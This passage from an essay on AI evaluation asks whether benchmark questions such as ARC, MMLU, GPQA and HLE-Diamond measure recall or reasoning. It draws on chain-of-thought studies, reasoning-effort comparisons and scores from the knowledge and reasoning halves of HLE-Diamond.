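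2. Far from Earth the pull is weaker, so the rocket's weight changes.
3. Mass is the amount of matter in the rocket, which doesn't depend on where the rocket is.

The corpus also has a sentence explaining that if you went to the Moon, your weight would change but your mass would not. A solver that finds this sentence only has to infer that the same is true of a rocket, which is a much smaller step.

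### ARC's question types

Clark and colleagues sampled 100 Challenge questions and listed eight types of knowledge and nine types of reasoning needed to answer them. The knowledge types are definitions, basic facts, structure, processes and causes, purpose, experiments, algebra, and spatial relations. For example, a purpose question asks for the main function of the circulatory system, and a spatial question asks how older rock came to lie on top of younger rock.

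The table gives an example of each type of reasoning. The last column, which is not from ARC, gives an ordinary statement that would answer or nearly answer the question for anyone who had read it.

| Type of reasoning | Example | Answer | Statement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question logic | Which of four items is not made from something grown in nature? | A plastic spoon | Plastic is a manufactured material |
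| Linguistic matching | What is a mineral? | A natural substance that makes up rocks | The definition of a mineral |
| Multihop | Which property of a mineral can you determine by looking? | Luster | Geologists judge luster by eye |
| Comparison | What does a red star probably have more of than the Sun? | Volume | Red giants are larger than the Sun |
| Algebraic | What offspring can two pea plants, Ss and SS, have? | Ss or SS | A worked example of the same cross |
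| Hypothetical | If the Sun were larger, what would life on Earth require? | A greater distance from the Sun | Planets of larger stars must orbit farther out to support life |
| Explanation | Why can steam cook food? | It transfers heat to cooler objects | Steaming cooks food by transferring heat to it |
| Spatial | Where does a sidewalk feel hottest on a clear day? | In direct sunlight | Pavement is hotter in the sun than in the shade |
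| Analogy | Which body system resembles the molecules that carry messages inside a cell? | The endocrine system | Hormones are the body's chemical messengers |

A textbook or a website could easily contain most of these statements. Clark and colleagues also list algebra and spatial relations as both knowledge and reasoning, so their lists do not completely separate the two. They call the relative sizes of the categories approximate because judging the main difficulty of each question is subjective. The annotators who later worked with Boratko rarely agreed on the reasoning labels.

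### Why the label depends on the solver

Whether a question needs reasoning can depend on the sentences that a search returns, as the redwood question showed, and on what the solver remembers. A child works out 7 × 8 by adding, while an adult remembers that it is 56 and doesn't have to reason. A search program in 2018 needed a chain of inference to answer the rocket question. A current language model has probably read many explanations of why astronauts keep their mass but not their weight, so it may only need to remember one.

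Benchmark questions that once required reasoning can become tests of recall as models train on more text and store more of the answers. A question meant to test recall can also become a test of inference, if a model cannot recall the fact but can derive it from others.

Accuracy alone can't separate the two abilities, even when a question clearly needs both. Suppose a question requires two facts, and a model recalls each with probability r and combines them correctly with probability s. If these chances are independent and we ignore lucky guesses, the model's accuracy is r²s. A model that recalls facts reliably but combines them poorly (r = 0.95, s = 0.70) scores 63%. So does a model that recalls facts less reliably but combines them almost perfectly (r = 0.80, s = 0.99). If both models were given the two facts, the first would score 70% and the second 99%. The oracle experiment on OpenBookQA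 worked on this principle, but such experiments are only possible if someone has written down the facts that each question needs.

### Letting the model work step by step

Another approach is to compare a model's accuracy when it must answer at once with its accuracy when it first writes out its reasoning steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Writing out steps should add little if the model has stored the whole answer, but it should help if the answer takes several operations, because the model can build on what it has already written.

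In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that reported results with and without written reasoning steps, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

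Researchers choose which results to publish, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 benchmarks themselves. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and the other told it to answer immediately. They checked that the immediate answers appeared within the first 60 characters of the reply. The largest gains from thinking step by step were about 67 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and about 42 points on MATH. It made little or no difference on commonsense questions or on the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC.

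The result for the Challenge Set is striking because the R in ARC stands for "reasoning". These models could either recall the answers or combine the facts without writing out steps. The stronger models also had little room to improve, which may explain part of the result. Any bias in the experiment probably favored writing steps, because the program that extracts the answers found none in 10% of GPT-4o Mini's immediate replies on the Challenge Set but found one in every reply with steps.

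A question can need reasoning even if writing out steps doesn't help. Sprague and colleagues included the logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. These present a short argument and ask, for example, what would weaken it, so there is little to recall. With worked examples in the prompt, eight of the ten models did slightly worse when they wrote out steps. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. A large gain from writing out steps is good evidence that a question takes several operations, but the lack of a gain is weak evidence about whether the model inferred or remembered the answer.

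### The equals sign in MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU and MMLU-Pro mix many kinds of questions, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts when step-by-step reasoning helps. They trained a classifier on the words in the questions and the models' replies, but it did no better than checking whether the question or the step-by-step reply contains an equals sign. About 10% of MMLU cases and about 42% of MMLU-Pro cases contain one.

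The published results include how much each group of questions contributed to the total gain. Dividing a group's contribution by its share of the questions gives the gain within that group. The table shows these gains for five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU, all | MMLU, with "=" | MMLU, without "=" | MMLU-Pro, all | MMLU-Pro, with "=" | MMLU-Pro, without "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
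| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 30 | 3 | 12.4 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 17 | under 1 | 11.4 | 28 | under 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 23 | 2 | 17.7 | 39 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 21 | 1 | 16.2 | 34 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 21 | 2 |

Writing out reasoning steps raised the 14 models' average score by 3.6 points on MMLU and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro. Much of the difference comes from the mix of questions. GPT-4o gained 17.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but it would have gained about 5, close to its gain on MMLU, if only 10% of its MMLU-Pro cases had involved an equals sign, as on MMLU. This makes sense because MMLU-Pro's builders added problems from university science and engineering courses. When people say that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than MMLU, they largely mean that it involves more calculation.

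Sprague and colleagues write that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU. That is nearly the highest share for any model. The median share across models is about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU-Pro, and for Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, it is only 10% on MMLU. On questions without an equals sign, the gain is small but usually not zero.

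Subject names are a poor guide to which questions involve calculation. Answering in steps raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro's business questions from 44.0% to 67.8%, almost exactly as much as on the mathematics questions, because many business questions require computing sums of money. On MMLU's medical genetics questions, steps eliminated 57% of the same model's errors, but there are only 100 questions, so the improvement from 93% to 97% is a difference of four questions.

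Because the equals-sign check looks at the model's own reply, it may put the same question into different groups for two models if one writes an equation and the other describes the calculation in words. Sprague and colleagues also left out questions for which the program could not read an answer. This excluded 13% of MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.1 8B when it wrote out steps, and the excluded questions were probably not typical.

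### What the written steps contribute

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why steps help with calculation. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney estimates a crowd at 48 people, and Kelly says that is 20% too high. Planning means turning this into an equation, 1.2x = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a small program, then either give the answer at once, work through the plan in steps, or pass it to a computer to run. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B with worked examples in the prompt. GSM8K-Hard has the same kind of problems with larger numbers.

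| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| Plan, then steps | 94.7% | 49.7% |
| Steps without a separate plan | 96.1% | 47.8% |
| Plan, then a computer runs it | 94.4% | 68.0% |

Writing a plan added only 3 points, while working through it added more than 50 on the ordinary problems. The model could usually find the right method but couldn't do all of the arithmetic without writing out the steps. On the harder numbers it made many mistakes even with steps, and a computer program did much better. Sprague and colleagues conclude that step-by-step answering is a "poor (but universal) approximation" of a program that solves equations.

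This is one of the clearer attempts to analyze reasoning through a model's written work, but it does not separate reasoning from recall. The word problems require almost no specialist knowledge. On a chemistry question, by contrast, a model might recall a formula, choose it over a similar one and apply it in a single line, and a reader can't tell which part was memory. A written step can also restate a conclusion the model had already stored.

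GPQA is a better test of whether step-by-step reasoning helps, since its questions require both expert knowledge and long derivations. Sprague and colleagues included it, but with worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored between 20% and 27%, with or without steps, which is about what guessing would produce. Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.8% with steps, whereas Lyu and colleagues measured about 61% for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size. Something probably went wrong in Sprague and colleagues' GPQA test, so its scores don't show whether steps help.

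### Models trained to reason at length

Sprague and colleagues prompted models to write out their steps. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and many of these models have a setting for reasoning effort. Comparing a model's scores at different settings is now the closest equivalent to comparing answers with and without steps, though a model on a low setting may still reason a little.

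GPQA can no longer distinguish well between the top settings. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on its "xhigh" setting and 96.1% on "max", a difference of less than one question.

Effort has a large effect on harder tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, for about ten times the cost per task. The gap between the lowest and highest settings also grew when Artificial Analysis made the index harder in October 2026, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. But most of the index tests coding, office and research work, and HLE-Diamond counts for only 10% of it. Even if Opus 5.5 had scored zero on HLE-Diamond at low effort, that test would account for less than 7 of the 23 points gained, and the rest must come from the other eight tests. The gain on the index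 is therefore weak evidence of how much effort helps on exam questions.

Extra reasoning also seems to help much less when the difficulty is visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning improved those answers far less than it improved answers about text and symbols. Some benchmarks meant to measure knowledge and reasoning include pictures, although perception is neither in the usual sense.

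### The two halves of HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond is unusual in having separate scores for reasoning and knowledge questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published both scores for two models run at maximum effort.

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

According to Artificial Analysis, each model writes an open answer without using tools, and a second model checks it against the key. Since the test is not scored as multiple choice, the gaps can't come from one half having options that are easier to eliminate.

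The gaps of 20 and 28 points are also too large to be luck, since the margin of error on a gap is about 6 points with 500 questions in each half. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra comes entirely from the knowledge half. Artificial Analysis did not explain how the test's makers divided the questions between the halves. The closest thing to a definition is in the introduction to the original exam, where Scale Labs says the exam tests both "depth of reasoning", with very hard mathematics as the example, and "breadth of knowledge" across subjects.

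The two percentages come from different questions, so the split doesn't by itself show that the leading models now reason better than they recall. A student who gets 78% in algebra and 58% in history isn't necessarily better at algebra, because the history exam may have been harder. To compare the halves we would need a common scale, such as the scores of human experts on both. The models may still reason better than they recall, which would fit with how developers have improved them. Developers can keep training a model on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, but the model can only recall an obscure fact if it has learned it.

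The knowledge half may be harder, but that doesn't explain everything. The two models tied on the reasoning half, so if the halves differed only in difficulty, they should have roughly tied on the knowledge half too. Astra is 8 points behind there, so Opus 5.5 seems to have more of whatever the knowledge questions require. But the tie may be misleading. If most of the remaining 22% of reasoning questions have wrong answer keys or are too hard for both models, the reasoning half could not show a difference between them even if there were one.

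Wrong answer keys in the knowledge half could also lower its scores. If the reasoning keys are all correct, a model would correctly answer 78% of the questions in either half, and it never matches a wrong key, then 26% of the knowledge keys would have to be wrong to produce Opus 5.5's score, and 36% to produce Astra's. Audits of the original exam found error rates approaching the lower figure in some subjects, but HLE-Diamond is supposed to be a cleaned-up version, and the same set of keys can't have two different error rates. Wrong keys probably explain some of the gap but not all of it.

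Images are another possible cause. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* reports that 272 HLE-Diamond questions (27%) include an image, about twice the share in the original exam. The firm did not report how they are divided between the halves. If all of them were in the knowledge half, and Opus 5.5 correctly answered 78% of the text questions there, an accuracy of 41% on the image questions would produce its whole gap. They are unlikely to all be in one half, but an uneven division would not be surprising, because identifying a specimen from a photograph sounds more like "knowledge" than "reasoning".

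Finally, the division between knowledge and reasoning questions may itself be unsound. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* describes the original questions as requiring "genuine understanding rather than information retrieval", yet half of the refined set is now labelled knowledge. Both descriptions can be true if "retrieval" only means searching the web, because a specialist may know things that are hard to find online, but they show how loosely people use these words. The makers also sorted the questions without knowing what any particular model had stored, so a model trained on the right paper may answer a question in the reasoning half purely from recall.

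Two experiments would test whether the knowledge and reasoning labels are accurate. If they are, raising a model's effort from low to maximum should improve its score more on the reasoning half than on the knowledge half, and giving it the relevant documents should help more on the knowledge half. If both halves responded in the same way, the labels would reflect the subjects of the questions more than what a model does to answer them.
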